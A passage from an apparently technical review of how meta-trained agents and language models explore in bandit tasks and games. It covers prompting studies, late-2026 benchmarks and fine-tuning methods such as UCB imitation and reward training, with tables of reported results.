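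METTA then reads the memory by passing a query through the updated network. The outer loop learns how to form keys, values and queries so that the fast updates store what the policy will need. At the end of an episode, METTA saves the final output as a summary vector and resets the memory. In later episodes it attends only to these summaries, of which there are at most nine in a ten-episode trial, instead of thousands of individual steps.

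After 1.5 million steps of training, the three agents behaved as follows:

| Agent | Share of maze visited per episode | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |

Overlap is the number of cells visited in both episodes divided by the number visited in either, so TrMRL's score of 1.000 means that it visited exactly the same cells each time. The score is this high partly because the agents always took their average action instead of sampling, which makes an agent that ignores its past repeat itself exactly. Overlap is also a rough measure, since an agent that has found the goal should repeat its route, but TrMRL's long episodes suggest that it was often repeating failures.

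In the maze, METTA succeeded much more often than the other methods, both on training mazes and on 24 new combinations of start and goal. Without the summaries, its success on new combinations stayed near zero for about the first half million training steps. Switching off the gradient updates within episodes also lowered its success a lot. On robot tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, METTA succeeded more than half the time on kinds of task it had never trained on. The agent can see its goal in these tasks, and switching off the updates made little difference.

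At 500 steps per episode, METTA took 2.2 milliseconds per decision and TrMRL took 9.2, though TrMRL was faster on short episodes. The maze comparison does not show whether transformers in general fail to use old episodes. A full trial can last 5,000 steps, so 1.5 million training steps amount to only a few hundred full-length trials, whereas AdA trained for 100 billion steps. Najar and colleagues included AMAGO among their baselines but did not measure how much it repeated its search.

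## How well pretrained language models explore without further training, 2024 to 2026

AdA, the decision-pretrained transformer and METTA learned to explore because researchers trained them on many tasks that required it. A general-purpose language model learns mostly by predicting text. Much of that text describes people trying things and changing their approach, and some of it explains bandit algorithms, so the model might learn to explore without being trained specifically to do so. From 2024, researchers tested this by describing a task in the prompt (the text given to the model), adding the results so far, and asking for the next action.

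### A five-armed bandit in the prompt

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Their main test problem had five arms and lasted 100 pulls. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four did so with probability 0.4.

The prompt varied in five ways, with two options each, giving 32 designs. The arms were either buttons to press or advertisements to show to users. The wording was neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploring and exploiting. The history listed every past pull, or gave only each arm's number of pulls and average reward. The model answered with one arm or with a probability for each arm, and it either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers ran all 32 designs on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 was about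 ten times as expensive, so they ran it on ten representative set-ups, with ten runs each.

Ten runs of 100 pulls are too few to tell a good explorer from a bad one by reward, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured behaviour that predicts trouble in longer trials:

- A suffix failure is a run in which the learner never chooses the best arm again after a given step. They counted from the halfway point.
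- Greedy frequency is the share of pulls on which the learner picks an arm with the highest average so far.
- A third measure, called evenness here, is the share of pulls that went to the least-used arm, multiplied by the number of arms. It is 1 if the learner splits its pulls equally and 0 if it never tries some arm.

Suppose arm A pays off 60 per cent of the time and arm B 40 per cent, and a learner has ten pulls. It tries A and gets 0, tries B and gets 1, then stays with B for the other eight pulls. This is a suffix failure, because the learner never returns to A, the better arm. B has the higher average on all eight pulls, so greedy frequency is 8 out of 8, and evenness is 0.2. A learner that alternates between A and B has no suffix failure and an evenness of 1. But if A's average stays ahead after the first two pulls, this learner's greedy frequency is 4 out of 8, because it keeps pulling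 B half the time despite the evidence that A is better.

The table compares some of the GPT-4 results with three standard algorithms. The last column rescales reward so that 0 is the average reward from a worse arm and 1 is the average reward from the best arm.

| Method | Suffix failures after halfway | Evenness | Greedy frequency | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
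| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summarised history | 60% | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 with hint, summary and reinforced reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 earned more reward than UCB over 100 pulls, even though it abandoned the best arm in half its runs. In the other runs it found that arm early and stayed with it, which gives a high reward in a short trial. Over 500 pulls, more than 60 per cent of runs ended in suffix failure, and GPT-4's reward fell well below that of the standard algorithms. It tended to stay with one arm for many pulls at a time, but its greedy frequency was only 0.52, so it was not simply choosing the arm with the highest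 average reward so far.

Only the last set-up in the table avoided both kinds of failure. It combined the button story, the hint, the summarised history and a request to reason, repeated at the end of the prompt. Without that repetition, 30 per cent of runs had suffix failures. In a longer test with 200 pulls and 40 runs, the successful prompt had suffix failures in 3 per cent of runs, and replacing its summarised history with the raw list of pulls raised this to 12 per cent. The successful prompt earned 0.54, against 0.70 for UCB, because it kept returning to poor arms. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. On an easier problem, with four arms and success rates of 0.75 and 0.25, most GPT-4 prompts avoided suffix failures.

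### Using evidence and gathering it

A summary of the history does the arithmetic for the model, so GPT-4's trouble with raw lists may have come from its arithmetic rather than its strategy. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-3, Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

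In the simplest test of exploitation, the model read a finished record of pulls on five arms and had to name the arm with the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the record got longer and the top two averages got closer. GPT-5-mini was right every time. Harris and Slivkins think the older models' errors partly explain the failures that Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw. If so, newer models should not be expected to repeat those failures.

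Exploiting is harder when the best arm depends on a context, such as numbers on a screen that change every round, because the model has to work out how context and reward are related instead of just averaging each arm's rewards. In a small version with two arms and two numbers, the GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size. GPT-4 did better than GPT-5.2 when it could write and run code, but the experiment then cost about $70 and took over six hours, instead of a few dollars and under five minutes. In a version with text contexts and a non-linear reward, ordinary linear regression found the best arm 70 per cent of the time and beat both GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, even when those models had help such as summaries. Harris and Slivkins didn't test GPT-5 models with code, and they left those models out of the larger experiments because of their cost or speed.

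To study exploration, Harris and Slivkins tested whether a model could pick a few options worth trying from a very large set. In one test, the arms were 1,682 films and the rewards came from one user's ratings. A model chose ten films, and UCB1 then ran on those ten for 1,000 pulls. The total reward was 735 with Mistral-7B's choices, 672 with Qwen-2.5's and 570 with ten random films. In another test, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and suggested titles, which were scored by their similarity to the real one. On experimental particle physics, five suggestions led to an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.52 for a method that picked existing titles close to the abstract.

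These tests measure what a model knows about which options are likely to be good. They don't measure whether it would return to an option after one poor result, which GPT-4 failed to do on the bandit. A practical system can use a language model to propose the options and a bandit algorithm to decide how often to try each one.

Reasoning models also seem to improve faster at using evidence than at gathering it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a four-button game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One button lights up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the 90 per cent button, and only that answer counts. Some buttons may be unavailable at each press. The best policy is to press the available button most likely to be the 90 per cent one, given the evidence so far, and it wins 67.8 per cent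 of games. The 46 people who completed the study won about 61 per cent, roughly the same as the best language model, GPT-5 mini.

The researchers split each player's shortfall into two parts. They replaced the player's final answer with the one that Bayes' rule gives for the same presses, and counted the improvement as the loss from poor inference. They attributed the rest to poor choices of what to press. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the loss from inference by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from pressing by only 3.0. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at inference, but all 36 model set-ups lost more than people did through their choice of presses, significantly so in all but one.

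GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 rounds, the button it pressed had about a 25 per cent chance of being the odd one, no better than picking at random. With extended reasoning, the figure was 61 per cent. The model therefore has much of the ability, but how much of it a test detects depends on how long the model is allowed to reason.

### Stuck near the first good answer

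In *Failing to Explore* (January 2026), JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution they could. Only the best result counted, so a bad query used up a turn but had no other penalty, and a good learner should search widely before settling.

In the first task, the model searches a hidden curve with several modest hills and one tall, narrow peak, and each query returns the height at one point. In the second, the model explores a tree of 772 nodes one neighbour at a time. Some branches give high rewards at first and then level off, while others start low and end high. In the third, the model sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions are met. Eighty of these conditions are copies of a single condition on four variables, and the model gets no clue about those four variables until it meets that condition. A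 random setting meets it one time in sixteen, so at least one of 24 random settings will meet it with a probability of 79 per cent. Changing one or two variables at a time is much less likely to work.

The study compared Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 with programs of a few lines that try random options first and then refine the best one. The table gives results for 48 queries as a share of the maximum possible score. The second number in each cell is the best result from four separate runs of 12 queries each.

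| Model | Hidden curve | Tree | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Splitting the queries into four short runs helped in most cases, even though one long run could in theory include all the same queries. It probably helped because each fresh start moved the model away from where it had been stuck. In one failed run on the hidden curve, Qwen2.5-7B spread out its first six queries and made the other 42 near hills it had already found. Replacing the history with a periodic summary that pointed out unexplored gaps nearly doubled its score on the curve, from 0.33 to 0.62.

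These results are better evidence about weak models, or models that reason little, than about strong ones. The researchers traced the behaviour in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B and ran GPT-5 only at its minimal reasoning setting. They also designed both the traps and the programs that avoid them. More reasoning did not obviously help, however, as GPT-5-mini did worse on all three tasks at the medium setting.

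### Options with names

Language models, unlike standard bandit algorithms, can be influenced by an arm's name, which may suggest how good its reward is. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much this matters with Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The three arms gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, with no noise in the main comparison. Their names were random codes, ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", words with positive or negative connotations, or descriptions that draw on world knowledge, such as fertile and barren land for a farmer. In the helpful version, the best name went with the best arm. In the misleading version, the names of the best and worst arms were swapped.

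The table shows regret on a clothing recommendation task, from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

| Model | Random codes | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Descriptions, helpful | Descriptions, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

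UCB1, which ignores the arms' names, had a regret of 0.15. When the names were random codes, Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well, so they could explore. When the names were meaningful, Qwen3 and OLMo mostly went straight to the arm whose name sounded best and stayed there.

Starting with the arm called "Highest" is sensible, since names usually mean something, and a payoff of 25 isn't obviously poor to a learner that doesn't know the scale. But never trying the other arms makes sense only for a learner that is almost certain the names are true, because one pull of each would have shown whether they were. This is the problem of the wrong prior again, but here the prior comes from ordinary text instead of a chosen set of training tasks.

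The models also explored much more when the same three arms gave negative rewards (−25, −50 and −75), although the gaps between the arms were identical. A separate test forced the first pull and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen3 and OLMo became much more likely to switch once the reward dropped below zero, while Gemini did so only in the clothing task with descriptive names. The models probably treat negative numbers as bad results because that is often what they meant in the training text.

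Warning the models that names might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot. Both prompts usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. Each main condition had only ten runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the largest, such as OLMo going from 0.00 to 1.00, are hard to explain as noise.

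### Learning from rewards or copying past attempts

A model may improve over repeated attempts at a task without learning from the rewards. In October 2026, Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing the rewards while leaving the attempts alone. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks, two made up of short programming problems and one a text simulation of school science experiments. Before each new attempt, the model saw up to ten earlier attempts with their scores. In other conditions, the scores were random, missing, or reversed so that the worst attempt appeared to be the best.

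All four versions beat a model that started afresh every time, and their learning curves were nearly the same. Reversed scores led to slightly worse results than true ones on the programming problems. The researchers then gave fixed sets of past attempts to six models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and two Qwen models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-4B. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement, 133 improved without any clear benefit from true scores, and only 14 did better with true scores than with both reversed and random ones. This count somewhat understates how much the models benefited from true scores, because it treats problems on which every version got full marks as cases where the scores made no difference.

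A closer look at Qwen3.5-9B suggests that it was mainly copying past attempts. When the model saw no past attempts, 16.3 per cent of its programs happened to match one of the ten in the stored set, and showing it the ten raised this to 34.3 per cent. Scores made good attempts slightly more likely and bad ones slightly less likely, but the largest effect of a score was only about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent. Telling the model not to repeat earlier failures hardly changed anything. Replacing the attempts with a reflection, a short text on what had gone wrong, reduced copying to about 12 per cent.

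This is a problem for exploration in particular, because a model should use a list of failures to avoid repeating them. Here the list made the model more likely to fail in the same way. Shuffling the lines or steps within the attempts barely changed performance, while attempts at a different problem made it worse.

*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested stronger models, including GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, giving them up to 20 attempts at the same problem in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. The models always saw their earlier attempts, but the feedback on those attempts varied by condition. They received no feedback, their own criticism, the results of running the code, or a statement of whether the answer was right.

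Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy was 66.8 per cent without feedback, 71.0 per cent with the model's own criticism and 79.3 per cent with the best kind of feedback. The version without feedback could also copy from earlier attempts, so copying can't explain the difference. False feedback, which always told the model that it was wrong or always that it was right, lowered scores by an average of 7.6 per cent on competition mathematics and 2.6 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

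Models that started out better also gained more. Tu and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the room left for improvement,

$$\Delta = \frac{S_{\max}-S_{\text{base}}}{1-S_{\text{base}}},$$

where $S_{\text{base}}$ is the score at the first attempt and $S_{\max}$ the best score reached with the model's own feedback. The correlation between $\Delta$ and $S_{\text{base}}$ averaged 0.50. It was 0.97 and 0.83 on the two programming benchmarks but only 0.33 and 0.24 on the two mathematical ones, and with eight models the lower figures could easily be chance. Taking the best of up to 20 rounds also flatters every condition, and being told whether an answer is right can turn a multiple-choice question into a process of elimination. Tu and colleagues treat that kind of feedback as an upper bound.

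Model size may account for part of the disagreement, since Kwon and colleagues tested no model known to have more than 100 billion parameters. But both studies tested GPT-5-mini, and true scores helped it on only 2 of 60 problems in the fixed-set test. The kind of feedback probably matters more. A model can learn what to change from an error message or a written criticism, but a score of 0.4 shows only that something is wrong. A bandit provides only scores, so the gains in *Chain-of-Experience* are weak evidence about how the same models would explore there.

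### The frontier models of late 2026

None of the studies above tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) came closer, testing eleven models on 20 new text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, the player gets promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Agents played five or ten episodes of each game and could keep notes between them. The table gives scores for some of the models and for the best human player of each game, out of 21 to 30 students.

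| Player | Best episode | Average episode | Gain from first to last episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human per game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

The other models were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 5 did not improve at all when the researchers erased its memory between episodes, so the gains come from experience. The best people had higher peak scores than the models, but this compares the top scorer among two dozen students with a model's average over three trials. Opus 5.5 and Astra did better than those top scorers on the average episode.

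Agents still show some of the older tendency to explore too little. In games that stayed the same from one episode to the next, the similarity between action sequences in consecutive episodes was 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the top three people. After a worse episode, people set a new personal best in the next one 33 per cent of the time, and agents did so 22 per cent of the time. The agent figures pool strong and weak models. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, Opus 5 in one run failed a few times to make more valuable gems, concluded that they were impossible, and kept making the ones it knew.

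*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents look for evidence without being told to. Agents choose among four actions under a hidden rule that changes partway through without notice, and they can test their own cases at any time. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.9, Qwen3.8-27B 37.7 and GPT-6 Luna 35.1. Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B scored between 8 and 21. Letting agents keep the evidence from cases they had already answered raised the average score by 9.4 points, and keeping the rule fixed raised it by 6.2. DeepSeek ran more tests per episode than Gemini, 113 compared with 88, but scored lower.

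The largest recent jump came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need the first time they play, so wasteful exploration lowers it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on games not released to the public rose from 0.51 per cent in March to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

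That figure depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and controls what it keeps in memory. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. With OpenAI's harness, the same model scored 99.9 per cent (Constantin, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, 2026). OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing old context (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Zeng and colleagues took unchanged Claude models to about 99 per cent on the public games by having them write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and plan with it.

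Near-perfect scores on this test are strong evidence that language models can explore. None of these late-2026 studies used a bandit with noisy payoffs, where one bad result proves little and the learner has to retry options, so they don't show how Astra or Opus 5.5 would do on one.

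## Training language models on bandit problems and decision games, 2024 to 2026

Language models may explore badly because nothing in their training rewarded exploration. From 2024, researchers tried fine-tuning them (training them further) on bandits and on games in which the player has to gather information. Some trained the model to copy a good algorithm such as UCB, as algorithm distillation had done with small transformers. Others let the model play and reinforced whatever earned reward, as in RL². Copying gives the model a target action at every step, but most tasks have no good algorithm to copy. Learning from reward doesn't require one, but the model has to explore usefully by chance before training can reinforce that behavior.

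### Copying UCB

In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate UCB. Their test set has 16 bandits with 5 or 20 arms and either binary or normally distributed rewards. The arms are presented as videos with meaningless two-letter names or as clothes with names such as Midnight Mirage Mittens. In two further tasks, the model recommends films to a stream of users, choosing one of 10 or 30 films for each user. The best film depends on the user, so the prompt gives each user's age, occupation and home county, along with five numbers that describe their taste.

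The researchers recorded 50 trials of UCB on the easiest bandit and 50 on the hardest, each lasting hundreds of pulls. Fine-tuning then minimised

$$\mathcal L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb E\big[\log \pi\big(a_t^{\mathrm{UCB}} \mid \phi(H_t)\big)\big],$$

where $H_t$ is the history so far and $\phi$ is the way the prompt presents it. The prompt can list every pull, summarise each arm, or print the two parts of each arm's UCB score, the average and the bonus, so that the model only has to add them and pick the largest.

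Nie and colleagues scored each method by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other methods in which it earned significantly more reward over 30 runs.

| Method | Win rate, bandits | Win rate, films |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, list of pulls | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, list of pulls | 45.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prepared history | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned on UCB | 65.6% | 89.3% |
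| UCB | 90.6% | 96.4% |

After fine-tuning, the small model outperformed the larger one on both kinds of task, though UCB still did much better on bandits. Some of the learning carried over to harder problems. Flash trained on easy five-armed bandits won 48.4 per cent of comparisons on hard 20-armed ones, compared with 34.0 per cent without training.

The film result is less impressive than it looks because the fine-tuned model reached 89.3 per cent only when the prompt contained the two parts of each UCB score. It reached 28.6 per cent when it had to work from the list. In the first case, ordinary code had already estimated each user's preferences and the uncertainty about them, so the model mostly had to add. On the plain bandits, the model did best when trained on the full list of pulls, so there it must have learned more of the procedure itself.

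### Reinforcing what earns reward

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) examined how Google's Gemma 2 models fail at bandits, then trained them on reward. With ten arms and 50 pulls, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models stopped exploring after trying about 65 per cent of the arms, while the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only a quarter. When the history repeated one arm many times, the smallest model chose that arm 96 per cent of the time, regardless of its rewards. The largest model did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it strongly favoured the best arm it had already tried.

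This happens even when the model knows the right method. Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute each arm's score and act on the result. It calculated the right arm in 87 per cent of cases. In 64 per cent of those cases, it still chose the arm with the best results so far instead of the arm with the highest score.

During reward training, the model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning, chose an arm, and received that arm's payoff. It lost 5 points if its answer named no valid arm. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how far each update can move the model, and an extra penalty kept the model close to its original version. The researchers trained the two smaller models for 30,000 updates on a pool of 512 bandits and tested them on new ones.

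Regret fell for both models. The 2-billion model also tried 12 per cent more of the arms, though it had tried fewer after the first 10,000 updates. This dip resembles the trap that Norman and Clune described, but the model recovered. Adding a bonus of 1 during training for each new arm it tried raised the share of arms tried from 50 to 70 per cent and lowered regret further. Without this training, the models still improved a lot when the researchers forced them to try every arm once at the start, so their main weakness was gathering evidence.

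Schmied and colleagues also trained a model to imitate UCB, using 32,000 trials, and its regret was about the same as UCB's. Training on reward came less close to UCB, but it did work on tic-tac-toe, where the state changes. The 2-billion-parameter model's average return against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing, as long as the prompt listed the legal moves.

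Fifty pulls are too few to judge exploration with 20 arms. UCB spends its first 20 pulls trying every arm once, and in those trials the untrained 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had lower regret than UCB.

### Games with no expert to copy

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, wanted a model to learn a general habit of gathering information, which could then carry over to tasks it had not seen. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of text tasks. They include twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper, a murder mystery and a bandit in which the model has 20 pulls and must then name the best arm. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters as follows:

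1. Have the model attempt each task 20 times, with settings that make its attempts vary.
2. Keep the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns, and pair it with a randomly chosen worse one.
3. Train the model to reproduce the winning attempts.
4. Train it further to prefer each winner to its paired loser.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization. For a winning attempt $w$ and a losing attempt $l$, it raises

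$$\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid h^w_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w_t\mid h^w_t)}-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid h^l_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l_t\mid h^l_t)}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training, $h_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sums cover only the model's own words, since it has no control over the replies. Tajwar and colleagues added the imitation objective from step 3 to keep the winners from becoming less likely in absolute terms.

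Training on about 22,500 attempts from all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47 per cent of its original value, while scores on standard tests of general ability hardly changed. To test transfer, the researchers trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth. Success at naming the bandit's best arm rose from 42.25 to 62.25 per cent without any training on bandits. Success also rose in other groups, though barely in Mastermind. The bandit group has a single test problem, so its result is weak evidence about bandits in general. The test also measures simple regret, which depends only on the final choice, so a model could do well while wasting most of its pulls.

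PAPRIKA can only pick out good behaviour that the model already shows now and then. Tajwar and colleagues expect it to do worse with a weaker starting model, and they expect full reinforcement learning, which takes more compute, to do better than PAPRIKA.

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, also train without an expert algorithm, by repeatedly fine-tuning the model on decision sequences with low regret. Computing regret requires knowing the true payoffs, which is easy in a synthetic bandit but usually impossible elsewhere.

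In both methods, selecting the best attempts risks selecting for luck. In a bandit, a player achieves the lowest possible regret by happening to start with the best arm and never trying another. A model that learns from such trials learns not to explore. Averaging over many attempts at the same task would reduce this risk.

In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) proved that training directly on regret can lead a very simple attention model to a known low-regret algorithm. Their learner sees the reward every option would have given, so it never needs to explore.

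### Copying and reward on the same bandit

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on the same problems. They fine-tuned the 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on five-armed bandits, training on trials of 50 pulls and testing on trials of 300. In the main setting, the arms' average payoffs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reward includes noise with variance 1. Always pulling the best arm would earn about 1.16 per pull on average. The prompt gives each arm's number of pulls and average reward, and asks the model to reason before it chooses.

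They trained the model in four ways:

- Imitation: the model learns from 32,768 UCB decisions, each with the calculation written out.
- Raw reward: the model receives whatever the arm paid.
- Regret-shaped reward: the model receives $(\mu_a-\mu_{\min})/(\mu^*-\mu_{\min})$, where $\mu_a$ is the true average of the arm it chose and $\mu^*$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are those of the best and worst arms. This removes the noise.
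- UCB-matching reward: the model receives 1 if it picks the arm that UCB would pick, and 0 otherwise. It has to work out its own way of getting there.

Chen and colleagues say that regret shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in theory. This is true of subtracting a constant for each problem, but dividing by the gap between the best and worst arms does not preserve the best policy exactly. The division makes a problem with nearly equal arms count as much as one with very different arms, and the model can't tell in advance which kind it has.

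The three reinforcement learning versions used up to 500 updates of 64 trials each, or 1.6 million pulls. Duan and colleagues' recurrent networks needed up to 250 million, though each pull here comes with up to 1,024 tokens of text. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average reward, 50 pulls | Average reward, 300 pulls | Best arm chosen, 300 pulls | Suffix failures from step 50 |
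|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Imitation | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Raw reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| Regret-shaped reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81.1% | 3.1% |
| UCB-matching reward | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% |

The untrained model had no suffix failures because it explored too much. Fewer than half of its first 50 pulls went to the arm with the best average so far. Every kind of training made it greedier and raised its reward substantially. The UCB-matching model did slightly better than UCB and chose the best arm more often.

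Training also made results vary more between trials. The untrained model picked the best arm a middling share of the time in most trials, while the trained model picked it either nearly always or hardly ever. A few bad trials barely lower the average reward. For example, if the model locks onto an arm that pays 0.3 less than the best one in a tenth of trials, the average drops by only 0.03.

The failure rates are uncertain because they come from only 64 trials per method. The 7.8 per cent rate represents five failures and UCB's 3.1 per cent represents two, a difference that could easily be chance. The 3-billion-parameter model failed more often with UCB-matching, in nine of 64 trials, but its untrained version had already failed in eight.

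The small model also learned much less from reward than from a teacher. Its average over 300 pulls rose from 0.43 untrained to 0.69 with raw reward and 0.75 with regret shaping, compared with 0.95 with UCB-matching and 1.04 with imitation. A model trained on reward has to work out which of many earlier pulls led to a good result, while one trained with a teacher finds out at every step whether its choice was right.

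Imitation generalised less well to unfamiliar problems. A 7-billion-parameter model had learned to copy UCB on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, so its training data contained no negative numbers. On one set of bandits with negative rewards, it made addition errors and, 78 per cent of the time, chose a different arm from the one it had scored highest. The UCB-matching model handled negative rewards better.

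When a good algorithm exists, these results favour training the model to copy it, especially if the model is small. But running the algorithm directly takes less compute and is more reliable, so the main reason to train a language model to explore is to handle tasks that have no such algorithm. The raw-reward result matters most for those tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter model's 1.01 is close to UCB's 1.04.

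### The formula the model learned

The UCB-matching model wrote out a formula in 98 per cent of its reasoning. It looked like UCB but had one change. With $Q$ for the arm's average, $N$ for the number of times the model had pulled it, $t$ for the total number of pulls and $C$ for a constant, the two scores are

$$\text{UCB: } Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}, \qquad \text{learned: } Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\log (N+1)}{N}}.$$

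The learned bonus for an arm depends only on that arm's own pulls, so it stays fixed until the model pulls the arm again, whereas UCB's bonus grows while the arm goes unpulled.

For an arm with two pulls and the teacher's constant, $C=0.5$, the UCB bonus is $0.5\sqrt{\log 50/2}=0.70$ at step 50 and $0.5\sqrt{\log 300/2}=0.84$ at step 300. The learned bonus is $0.5\sqrt{\log 3/2}=0.37$ at both steps.

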